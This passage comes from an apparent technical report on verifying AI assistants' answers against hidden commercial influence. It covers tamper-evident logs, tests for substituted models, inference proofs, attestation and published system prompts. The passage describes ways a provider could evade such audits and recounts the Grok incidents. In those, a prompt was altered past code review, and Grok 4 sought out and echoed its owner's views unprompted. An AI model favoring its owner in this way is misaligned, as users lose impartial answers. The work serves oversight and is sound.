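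A witness's signature shows only that this witness has seen a single, growing log, so the provider could show a second log to people who rely on a different witness. To prevent this, users and auditors should accept a tree head only if enough witnesses from an agreed list have signed it. If the list has five witnesses and a tree head needs four signatures, two conflicting tree heads would need eight, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If two signatures were enough, the provider could send one version to witnesses A and B and the other to C and D, and all four could follow the rules without noticing the fraud.

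Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, published in 1991, uses a related idea. A document's hash determines, effectively at random, which other customers must sign its time stamp. If a tenth of all customers would help with a fraud and each time stamp needs ten signatures, a cheat would have to try about ten billion versions of the document to draw ten accomplices. An AI provider would probably have only a few fixed witnesses, so their independence would matter a great deal. Five witnesses that all depend on the provider for funding would offer little protection.

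A draft specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) covers logs in which one party writes the entries, runs the log and signs its tree heads. An AI provider would most likely choose this arrangement. The draft requires a witness to be someone other than the log's operator.

### Why Certificate Transparency had force

The best-known use of these methods is *Certificate Transparency*, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper designed in 2012. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority states that the site's key belongs to the bank's web address. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor can obtain a certificate for that address. Browsers would accept it, and the bank might never find out.

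Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public append-only logs. Laurie explains in a draft of the specification that the logs ensure the owner of an address can detect a false certificate, though they do not prevent an authority from issuing one. A bank, for example, can search the logs for its own name and raise the alarm if it finds a certificate it never requested.

Browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging. Without this requirement, the authorities could have chosen which certificates to log, and the system would have achieved little. In 2019, Cox described how Google Chrome checked that a known log contained a website's "enhanced validation" certificate before accepting it. Websites have no use for a certificate that visitors' browsers refuse, so authorities had a strong commercial reason to log what they issued.

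The cryptography would be fairly easy to adapt to an AI assistant. In *Transparency Overlays and Applications*, Chase and Meiklejohn (2016) formally analyzed such logs and needed only two components, a signature scheme and a way of committing to a growing list, which an ordinary hash function can supply. The enforcement would be much harder to reproduce. Browser makers could pressure certification authorities because they were usually separate companies. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT's models and the app that displays the answers, so if it kept a log, its own app would have to refuse answers missing from it. An outside party would have to impose that requirement, perhaps a regulator or a large business customer whose own software discarded answers without proof of logging.

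The two kinds of log would also differ in who can spot a false entry. Certificates are public, so a bank can recognize one it did not order. Answer records would contain commitments, which look like random characters to everyone except the provider and anyone it has shown the contents. Volunteers could verify that nobody had changed the log, but they could not browse it for sponsored answers.

### Logging systems built for language models

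Three projects from 2026 apply hash chains or trees to language models. None of them uses witnesses, and only one publishes its hashes.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) describes a log that covers a model's whole life within an organization. The log has entries for registering datasets, fine-tuning, evaluation and deployment, and for human decisions such as approving a release or waiving a standard control. In one example, an imaginary bank has to work out, months later, which model version and prompt template were in use when its chatbot gave a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. An auditor investigating commercial influence would face much the same task.

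While a model is in service, the team's software records a hash of each request and each response, along with the response time. The request hash could miss commercial inputs because the software computes it from the request that reaches the server. If the server then adds a system prompt, memories or a sponsor's text, the hash does not cover them.

The entries form a hash chain in an ordinary file, which the organization itself keeps. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger arrangements, such as outside timestamps or a shared ledger run by a neutral party, but their software does not include them. They also write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this works only if the auditor already knows the latest hash or the number of entries, because a shortened chain is still valid. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of it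 and no tampering tests.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, July 2026) presents a small software library that traces a conclusion back to its evidence. The library has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation (a human reviewer's approval). Each event links to the events it depends on. If an assistant searches documents before answering, a reviewer could follow the links from the answer back to a hash of every retrieved passage. That would help identify a sponsored document in the context, but it would not show which documents the software had passed over unless the provider also recorded them.

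The organization again keeps the log, in a single file. Nakrani found that recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, about 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list (0.24 microseconds). But a language model typically takes thousands of times longer to produce an answer than recording an event takes. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Checking time grows in proportion to the chain's length, so at that speed a billion events would take more than three hours.

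Nakrani also ran 2,000 tampering trials, 500 each for editing an event, reordering two events, deleting one and inserting a forged one. The library detected all of them, but the simulated attacker left the remaining hashes unchanged. Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could recompute the whole chain after a change, and leaves the remedy, publishing the latest hash elsewhere, to future work. At the recording speeds he measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 events would take about four seconds. The library detected every deletion even though a chain alone cannot reveal the loss of its last event, so the trials may never have removed that one.

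*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), published in September, describes the most complete of the three systems. The system records AI agents' actions in eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, the resulting changes, the sources in the context, the code in use, and which other agent delegated the task. It stores the sources and code as hashes and deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning.

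These fields would help an auditor find an ad that came from a tool, because the record includes the tool's response. They are less suited to ordinary conversation, because the system creates an event when an agent does something such as calling a tool or changing a file. If an assistant recommended a salsa without using any tools, the system might not create an event. None of the eight fields is explicitly for the system prompt or the model's weights.

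The operator keeps the records and can encrypt their contents, with a separate key for each event. It can then let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The system chains the events together and groups them into batches, usually of 100, with a Merkle tree over each batch. The hash for batch *t* is

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ || *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *M*ₜ is the root of the batch's tree. The operator then publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. This does the same job as Surety's notices in the newspaper, but it can happen every few minutes.

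Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. In a "fork", the operator prepares a second version of the log from some point onward, as it would for a split view. The table shows the share of attacks each version of the system detected.

| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
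| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the last event because no later event depended on it. The result for forks is more relevant to a dishonest provider. Both versions of a forked log are valid on their own, so the system could tell them apart only by comparing them with the published hashes. The perfect scores for detecting edits and deletions without published hashes depend on the attacker leaving the stored trees unchanged. An owner who rebuilt the trees after an edit would in effect have created a fork and escaped detection.

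The complete system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Every hundredth event closes a batch and took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the signed blockchain transaction. The median doesn't reflect these slower events, which raise the average to roughly 350 microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a system in regular use would submit the transaction in the background.

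They estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network connected to the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower price, a billion events would cost about $23,000. A busy assistant could reduce this by using much larger batches, which would still fill quickly.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the five options they compared, only a blockchain lets strangers verify a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. This advantage is limited because auditors must still know which blockchain account belongs to the provider, and a provider with two undisclosed accounts could publish a different log under each. To rule this out, the provider would have to announce one official account in advance, and it could just as easily announce a list of witnesses.

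None of the three teams tested its system on ad serving or at close to the scale of a public assistant. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events, plus 38 real ones from a coding agent. Nakrani's largest test had 100,000 events, fewer than the 127,000 conversations that four researchers generated for the August audit of ChatGPT's ads. An assistant that gave a billion answers a day would need to log an average of about 11,600 per second. Crosby and Wallach came closer to that rate in 2009, when they logged 80 million events at 1,750 per second on one processor core, or 10,500 per second if other hardware handled the signatures. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though a large provider would have to combine records from thousands of servers into one log.

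### Records that were false when written

All of these methods protect a record from the moment a hash covering it reaches someone outside the company, but they cannot establish that the record was true. Suppose a provider's software adds a sponsor's sentence to the context, then writes an answer record that commits to the context without that sentence. The record will still have a valid inclusion proof, and every later tree head will be consistent with it. Honest witnesses will countersign all of those tree heads because they check only that the log has grown correctly.

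Nakrani acknowledges assuming that the software records events accurately when they happen. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that they guarantee the integrity of events that reach their recorder, but not that every event reaches it. A provider could also leave an answer out of the log.

Without a log, a provider can wait until somebody complains about an answer and then falsify that single record. A log with frequent tree heads makes this harder, because the provider has to decide whether to lie when it produces the answer, before it knows which answers an auditor will examine. To avoid being caught, it would have to falsify the record of every answer that a sponsor had influenced, probably with software written for the purpose, and the engineers who wrote that software would know what it did.

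## Recording which model produced an answer

An answer record has to identify the model version that produced the answer. The provider first needs to describe that version exactly, which mostly takes careful record-keeping. It is much harder to show that this version, and no other, produced a particular answer. Researchers have tried statistical tests, reruns, cryptographic proofs and special processors.

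### What a model-version entry must fix

The entry starts with a hash of the weights. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each fills 800 gigabytes, which a server hashing two gigabytes per second can process in under seven minutes. The provider has to do this only once per release. But the same weights can give different answers depending on how the provider runs them, so the entry must also cover the following:

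- *Numerical precision* is the number of digits the software keeps for each weight and calculation. Providers often *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory.
- An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behavior while leaving the main weights as they were.
- *Routing* software sends each question to one of several models, for example a slower one for hard problems.
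- *Sampling settings* control the random draw of tokens. One of them, the *temperature*, makes unlikely tokens more or less common.
- *Serving software* is the program that runs the model and returns its output.

| Component | What to record | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every weight file | The provider switches to a version fine-tuned to favor a sponsor |
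| Precision | Number format of weights and calculations | A compressed copy decides close calls between brands differently |
| Adapters | Hash of each adapter used for the answer | An adapter trained on a sponsor's material runs on top of unchanged weights |
| Routing | Model chosen and version of the routing rules | Shopping questions go to a different model |
| Sampling | Temperature, cut-offs, penalties and random seed | A setting makes a brand name more likely |
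| Serving software | Hash of the program and its libraries, and the type of processor | New code adjusts token probabilities |

A product name does not identify which model produced an answer, because the provider can later attach the same name to different weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. All nine model developers in the study offer programmers dated or otherwise versioned names. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which exact version the chatbot was using. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify how they correspond to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the name programmers can select.

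Even if a developer had given an exact model name, outsiders would have had to trust that it was correct. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders verify that the named model was the one answering them. They relied on public information, so the developers may keep much better records internally.

They also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models. One of these, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, which shows that fixed versions are practical in a commercial service. A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

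### Seer Interactive's 46 days

Without a public record of versions, outsiders can only infer changes from the answers. The marketing firm Seer Interactive did this in early 2026, using 206,412 ChatGPT answers it had collected for 43 brands since mid-November. Starting around 1 December, the average number of citations per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4. OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January. Seer's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* concludes that OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks secretly preparing ChatGPT for advertising.

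The jump in citations is large, but we can only guess at the motive. OpenAI might have changed its web search or released a new model for reasons unrelated to ads. Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. Seer reports that 24 of the 43 brands (55.8 per cent) lost visibility, but if each brand were equally likely to gain or lose, 24 or more would lose about 27 per cent of the time. However, Seer also reports a statistically significant fall in average visibility. It also found that questions seeking advice became 31 per cent more common. Tracking tools normally send questions their users have chosen, so this could be a change in Seer's own sample, which might also have affected the number of citations.

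Seer has an interest in the conclusion, because on the same page it promotes its service for tracking brands in AI answers and warns companies not to be without such data.

A public version log could have settled part of this. If a component's hash had changed on 1 December, the log would have confirmed that OpenAI altered something that day, as Seer claimed, and shown which component it was. If no hash had changed, the cause would have to be outside the logged components, perhaps in the search tool or Seer's questions. The log could not have shown why OpenAI made a change, but an auditor with access to both versions could have tested whether the new one recommended advertisers more often.

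### Testing for a substituted model from outside

A provider could also log one model and run another. Most research on detecting this is about companies that sell access to an expensive model but quietly answer some requests with a cheaper one to save money. The tests developed in this research might also detect a version altered for a sponsor.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an early evaluation, found that a dishonest provider could evade most of the available methods for detecting a substituted model. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized copy did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it claim to be something else. Another method was a statistical test comparing many answers from the service with many from a genuine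 copy. When the provider used the substitute for only 20 per cent of requests, the test flagged it about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider.

*Log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, are much more informative when a provider discloses them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and averaged its log probability. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the test compares a service with its own past behavior. Somebody running it from November 2025 might have been able to date a change in a model that OpenAI offers to programmers. Users of the ChatGPT app can't run the test there, because the app shows them only text.

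Later tests that use text alone have improved, but they require a genuine copy of the claimed model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, rank each answer from the service among answers that the auditor's copy gives to the same question. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead measures how surprising an answer is to the auditor's copy. The auditor computes each token's surprisal *s* (the negative logarithm of its probability), along with the expected surprisal *H* and the variance σ² at that point in the text. The score for the whole answer is

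*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²),

summed over its tokens. An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero, and a score above 3 suggests a different author. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still exceed 3.

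The developers tried this on 26 honest services and wrongly flagged each of them in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, they detected it with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. In some of the same trials, an adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test detected nothing. With default settings, however, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10 per cent share of answers from the previous release of one model when that release ran on the model developer's platform, even with 400 requests.

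Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of ChatGPT's weights to test against. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need weights. It compares a reseller's answers with those of a trusted service, using 250 requests. This works for closed models that several companies sell, but for ChatGPT the only service to compare against would be OpenAI's own. Miao also found that changed settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

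These tests, like the outside comparison of answers with and without ads, cannot show how a particular past answer was produced. They are also less likely to detect alterations when a smaller share of answers is altered, and a sponsor might influence far fewer than one answer in ten.

### Rerunning the answer

An auditor with access to the provider's confidential records could load the logged model version, give it the logged context and check whether it produces the same answer. Rerunning one answer takes about as much compute as producing it did, if the provider has kept the old weights and software.

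To reproduce an answer, the software must repeat the random draw exactly, but the text may still differ. Cai and colleagues removed the randomness by having the software always pick the most likely token. They sent 100 questions to two small models, both through commercial services and on their own machines, and the answers never matched exactly.

Rounding is a likely cause. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 also gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on the type of processor, the software version and how many other users' requests it is handling. The differences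 are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

A provider can prevent this by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it is usually slower. Otherwise, the auditor can feed the recorded answer back through the model and check whether the model might have chosen each token. The text cannot diverge because the model reads the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones.

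This check could easily miss advertising. In the earlier salsa example, both brands were plausible first choices, so a provider could swap brand A for brand B and pass. If the log also contains the random number behind each draw, the auditor can check that this number leads to brand B. Even then, a provider could keep trying random seeds until brand B came up, which at a 9 per cent chance would take about eleven attempts on average. Preventing this would require the provider to commit in advance to a rule that determines the seed for every request.

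Checking part of the calculation takes less computation than repeating all of it. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider commits to the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, and others rerun the calculation at randomly chosen positions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check of the values along a path through the network. The check takes 12 milliseconds and uses about 3.4 megabytes of evidence. Spot checks like these are best at catching a completely different model, and they could miss an adjustment that affects only a few values.

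### Random audits with IMMACULATE

Many providers will not show their weights to an auditor. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, propose a system of random audits that keeps the weights secret:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model that it claims to run, at full numerical precision.
2. While answering, its server stores the model's *logits*, the raw scores from which the software computes token probabilities. It sends the user a commitment to these logits with the answer.
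3. An auditor sends questions that look like ordinary traffic. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the committed model again, making it follow the tokens of the original answer, and proves how far the stored logits are from the recomputed ones.

Small distances are normal because of rounding. Guo and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical token probabilities. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of tokens in honest runs. The share rose to 1.7 per cent when the server used a coarser number format, and to 11 per cent when a model with 8 billion weights replaced the original.

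One audit is often not enough. At the thresholds that Guo and colleagues chose, it caught the coarser format between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of the time, and a smaller model between 42 and 99 per cent of the time. They estimate that it would wrongly flag an honest answer less than once in 100,000 audits, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests. Repeated audits make up for a low detection rate. If the provider cheats on a fraction α of its answers, and an audit of such an answer detects the cheating with probability *d*, the number of audits needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once is

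*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − α*d*).

For α = 10 per cent and *d* = 1 per cent, that is about 3,000 audits, which is very few for a service with millions of users.

Storing the logits and committing to them slowed the server by 1 per cent or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, but the provider does this only for audited requests. Storage could be a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues estimate about a kilobyte per token, so a billion 500-token answers a day would need 500 terabytes of storage a day. They suggest deleting the stored values if nobody requests an audit within a set time. The provider could then no longer produce this proof for those answers.

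The *IMMACULATE* prototype computed its proofs inside Intel TDX, a protected area of an ordinary processor, so anyone relying on those proofs has to trust Intel's hardware. Guo and colleagues describe the system as working without trusted hardware, but by "trusted hardware" they seem to mean special graphics processors.

The system is also a poor match for advertising. Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests to save money. A provider that wanted to earn money from sponsors might steer users toward them only when those users were about to buy something. If it altered one answer in a thousand, and audits detected those answers as well as they detect cheating to save money, the formula gives about 300,000 audits to catch it. Auditors could lower that number by asking mostly shopping questions.

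### Zero-knowledge proofs

To use a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches a file to each answer. The file proves that those weights, applied to a given input, produce the given output. Anyone with the commitment can check this without learning the weights or trusting a processor.

To create the proof, the provider rewrites the model's calculations as equations over whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges about them. Most of the equations are long sums. A method called *sumcheck* reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30. In each round, the provider's answer must be consistent with its previous one, and a provider that started from a false total will almost certainly contradict itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang,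 2026) explains that for functions that are awkward to write as equations, the provider can instead prove that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs.

Such a proof is fast to check but slow to create, because it has to account for every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI processors handle badly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days.

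Proving has since come to require much less computation. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a prototype, FlashProve. It can prove about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that speed, a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds to prove. The proof is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Proving a request uses 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally.

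FlashProve would still be impractical to use on every answer from a free assistant. Its weight commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. An assistant giving a billion answers a day would reach that limit in 23 minutes and generate nearly 19 petabytes of proofs a day. A provider could more realistically prove a small random sample of answers, or those that users had challenged.

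It would also have to change how it serves the model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a long system prompt alone could exceed. The prototype covers a whole-number version of the model without random sampling, so an answer generated in the usual way may differ from the one it can prove. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic presents FlashProve as research and that no laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

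Other systems relax some of these limits. *Sable* (2026) reports a proof covering about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, though only the last 16 were generated and the rest were random input. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed, and Infobae reports that Attestable has not published its code.

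*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes the design closest to what an advertising auditor needs. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together, and runs the model with its usual arithmetic and random sampling. The proof checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation. To limit the number of checks, the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation or of the generated tokens. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes about 6.6 times as many checks. Song acknowledges that the system may not catch small changes to the output. A provider trying to avoid the cost of running its advertised model would have to change far more than that, but an advertiser might be satisfied with having a single brand name inserted into an answer.

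### Hardware attestation

*Hardware attestation* adds little enough overhead to cover every answer. When a suitable processor starts up, it hashes the software it is about to run and signs a statement containing this hash, called a *measurement*, with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The measured software could then hash the weights as it loads them and sign each answer record. To check an old answer, an auditor would verify the signatures, find the measurement in a published list and read the matching source code to learn what the software did.

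Cai and colleagues found that the protected server, running a small model on an H100, produced about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once, and 15 per cent fewer when handling only one.

The guarantee covers only what happens inside the protected area. If an unprotected program adds a sponsor's sentence before the context arrives, or edits the answer after it leaves, the attestation will still be valid. A measurement is also of little use if the auditor cannot find out which code it belongs to. Attestation also depends on the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have defeated attestation hardware by physically tampering with it, which a provider could do to the machines in its own data centers.

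Companies have mostly turned to this technology to keep data secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, presents it as a way to protect the company's model weights and user data.

### Apple's public log of production software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, combines attestation with a public log. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, using servers that run on Apple's own processors. Apple publishes the measurements of all production software in an append-only log, and has promised to release the software itself for inspection within 90 days of logging it. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server has attested to running software in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

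The device rejects unlogged software, so it helps enforce logging somewhat as browsers did for Certificate Transparency. However, Apple makes both the servers and the device that checks them.

Google and Meta have built similar systems. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in protected environments. Google commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and relies more on that review to support its claims publicly than on releasing all the production software for anyone to inspect, as Apple does. Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, runs AI features in WhatsApp on protected processors from other manufacturers. The user's app checks the server's measurement against a ledger kept by a third party, which makes it harder for Meta to show different people different versions of the ledger.

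All three companies designed these systems to prevent themselves from reading users' requests, not to help an auditor reconstruct an old answer. Apple's servers delete the request and the response when they finish. An auditor could use the public log to learn which software releases Apple had approved for its servers by a certain date, but no record would link one of those releases to a particular recommendation. An assistant with ads could use the same kind of log, but would have to add signed records of its answers.

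### Why a weight hash cannot rule out commercial training

Even conclusive proof of which weights produced an answer would not show how the provider trained them. If a provider trains a model to favor advertisers and publishes its hash, the weights will match the hash, a rerun will reproduce the biased answer, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the committed model produced it. The hash is still useful because it prevents the provider from substituting a more neutral model when an auditor asks to test the one that was in service.

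Researchers are also developing proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a committed model reaches a claimed training score on text the auditor chose. One proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof shows how well the model does on that text, but not which data or rewards the developer used to train it.

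Other systems that Xia and colleagues review can prove that each step of fine-tuning used data the developer had committed to. An auditor would still need to read that data and decide whether, for instance, a thousand positive hotel reviews were included to make the model more helpful or to benefit a hotel chain.

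## Publishing system prompts and their hashes

A provider can favor a sponsor without changing the model's weights. Wu and colleagues found that one sentence in the system prompt made most of the models they tested recommend the more expensive of two similar flights. But a system prompt is ordinary text, so a provider that wanted outsiders to check it for commercial inputs could publish it.

### What providers publish and leave out

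Anthropic started publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date, as the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). Anthropic keeps older versions online with their dates. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has versions from 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026, so an auditor examining an answer from 5 November would need the 30 October version.

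The Opus 5 prompt begins with a list of Anthropic's products for Claude to describe if the user asks. This list is a commercial input in the wide sense, because it serves the provider's business, and it is present in every conversation that uses the prompt. An auditor would need to know what each commercial input was, because a record of only whether one was present would be "yes" for every answer.

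Anthropic publishes only some of its system prompts. Its *System prompts* covers the "core" prompts of the website and mobile apps but not the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

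Willison also asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt does not mention. Claude described detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that Anthropic's software adds for features such as memory and web search. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but Willison had reported in 2025 that the published prompts lacked descriptions of various tools. An unpublished block could matter for advertising if, for example, its web search instructions favored certain shops.

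Two further details would complicate an audit. Anthropic can add reminders during a conversation when something triggers an automatic filter, and the Opus 5 prompt names six of these reminders without giving their full wording. Anthropic also redirects some questions from Fable to Opus 5 for safety reasons, in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, so an auditor who went by the model the user had selected could look up the wrong prompt.

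The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. It found that only Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published system prompts for their leading models (*Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish its chat prompts, which conflicts with the institute's finding on xAI. He may have discounted xAI's repository, or xAI may have stopped updating it.

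OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A hidden instruction to praise a sponsor would presumably break this commitment, but users cannot check for one because OpenAI does not publish the messages.

European rules may give regulators more information about system prompts than the public gets. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Regulators still couldn't use the report to identify the prompt behind a particular answer, because providers revise their prompts between reports.

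### The Grok incidents of 2025

xAI began publishing its prompts after an embarrassing failure. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on the social network X. The bot then posted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In its statement, which IT-Online quotes, xAI explained that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies.

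xAI also admitted that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. This was at least the second such incident, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for biased answers in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recalls.

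xAI then put its prompts in a public GitHub repository and promised that the public could review every change. An employee who wanted to help a sponsor could have bypassed the review in the same way. If xAI's servers had automatically logged a commitment to each prompt they loaded, the log would have recorded when the prompt changed, even though nobody had approved the change.

The published prompts soon differed from the ones in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text never appeared in the repository's history. If xAI's explanation was right, Grok had been running on a prompt that xAI had never published. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever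 a new prompt went into service.

Even a perfect repository would not have revealed another problem from the same month. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model could identify xAI as its maker and tried to align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, the model favored its owner's views without being instructed to in the prompt, and a model might favor its owner's products in the same way.

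GitHub's history is also weaker evidence than it appears. The underlying software, Git, links successive versions in a hash chain, but the repository's owner can rewrite the chain and choose the dates. Willison openly backdates each entry in his own archive of Claude's prompts to match the date Anthropic gives. Copies that other people made at the time are harder to dispute. Willison's software checks for changes every day, so his archive could expose a later edit to an old prompt.

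### Hashing a prompt

A provider that wants to keep its prompt private can publish a hash instead and show the text only to an auditor. The auditor's copy must then match the original character for character. The SHA-256 hash of "hello world" begins b94d27b9, and without the space it begins 936a185c. Adding an invisible line break after "hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 5891b5b5. The provider has to store exactly what its software sent to the model, because text copied from a web page may not match.

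When a system prompt changes, its new hash doesn't show how much of the text changed. Correcting a comma and adding a sponsor's slogan both produce a completely different hash.

A plain hash may reveal the hidden part of a text when the rest is public. Suppose a provider publishes its prompt except for one line, along with a hash of the complete text. An outsider suspects that the missing line recommends a brand. A million brands and a thousand possible wordings give a billion candidates, which a single graphics card could test against the hash in less than an hour. If the missing text were a user's city, there would be far fewer candidates, and the outsider could find the city almost immediately.

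A commitment prevents this, because the outsider would also have to guess its secret random number. The provider should use a fresh number for every piece of user data. Otherwise, two users in the same city would have identical commitments, and someone who knew one user's city would also know the other's.

Reusing the number for the standard part of the prompt would let the public see that a million answers used the same text, and see when the provider switched to another, without revealing either version.

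### Committing to a template and its fields

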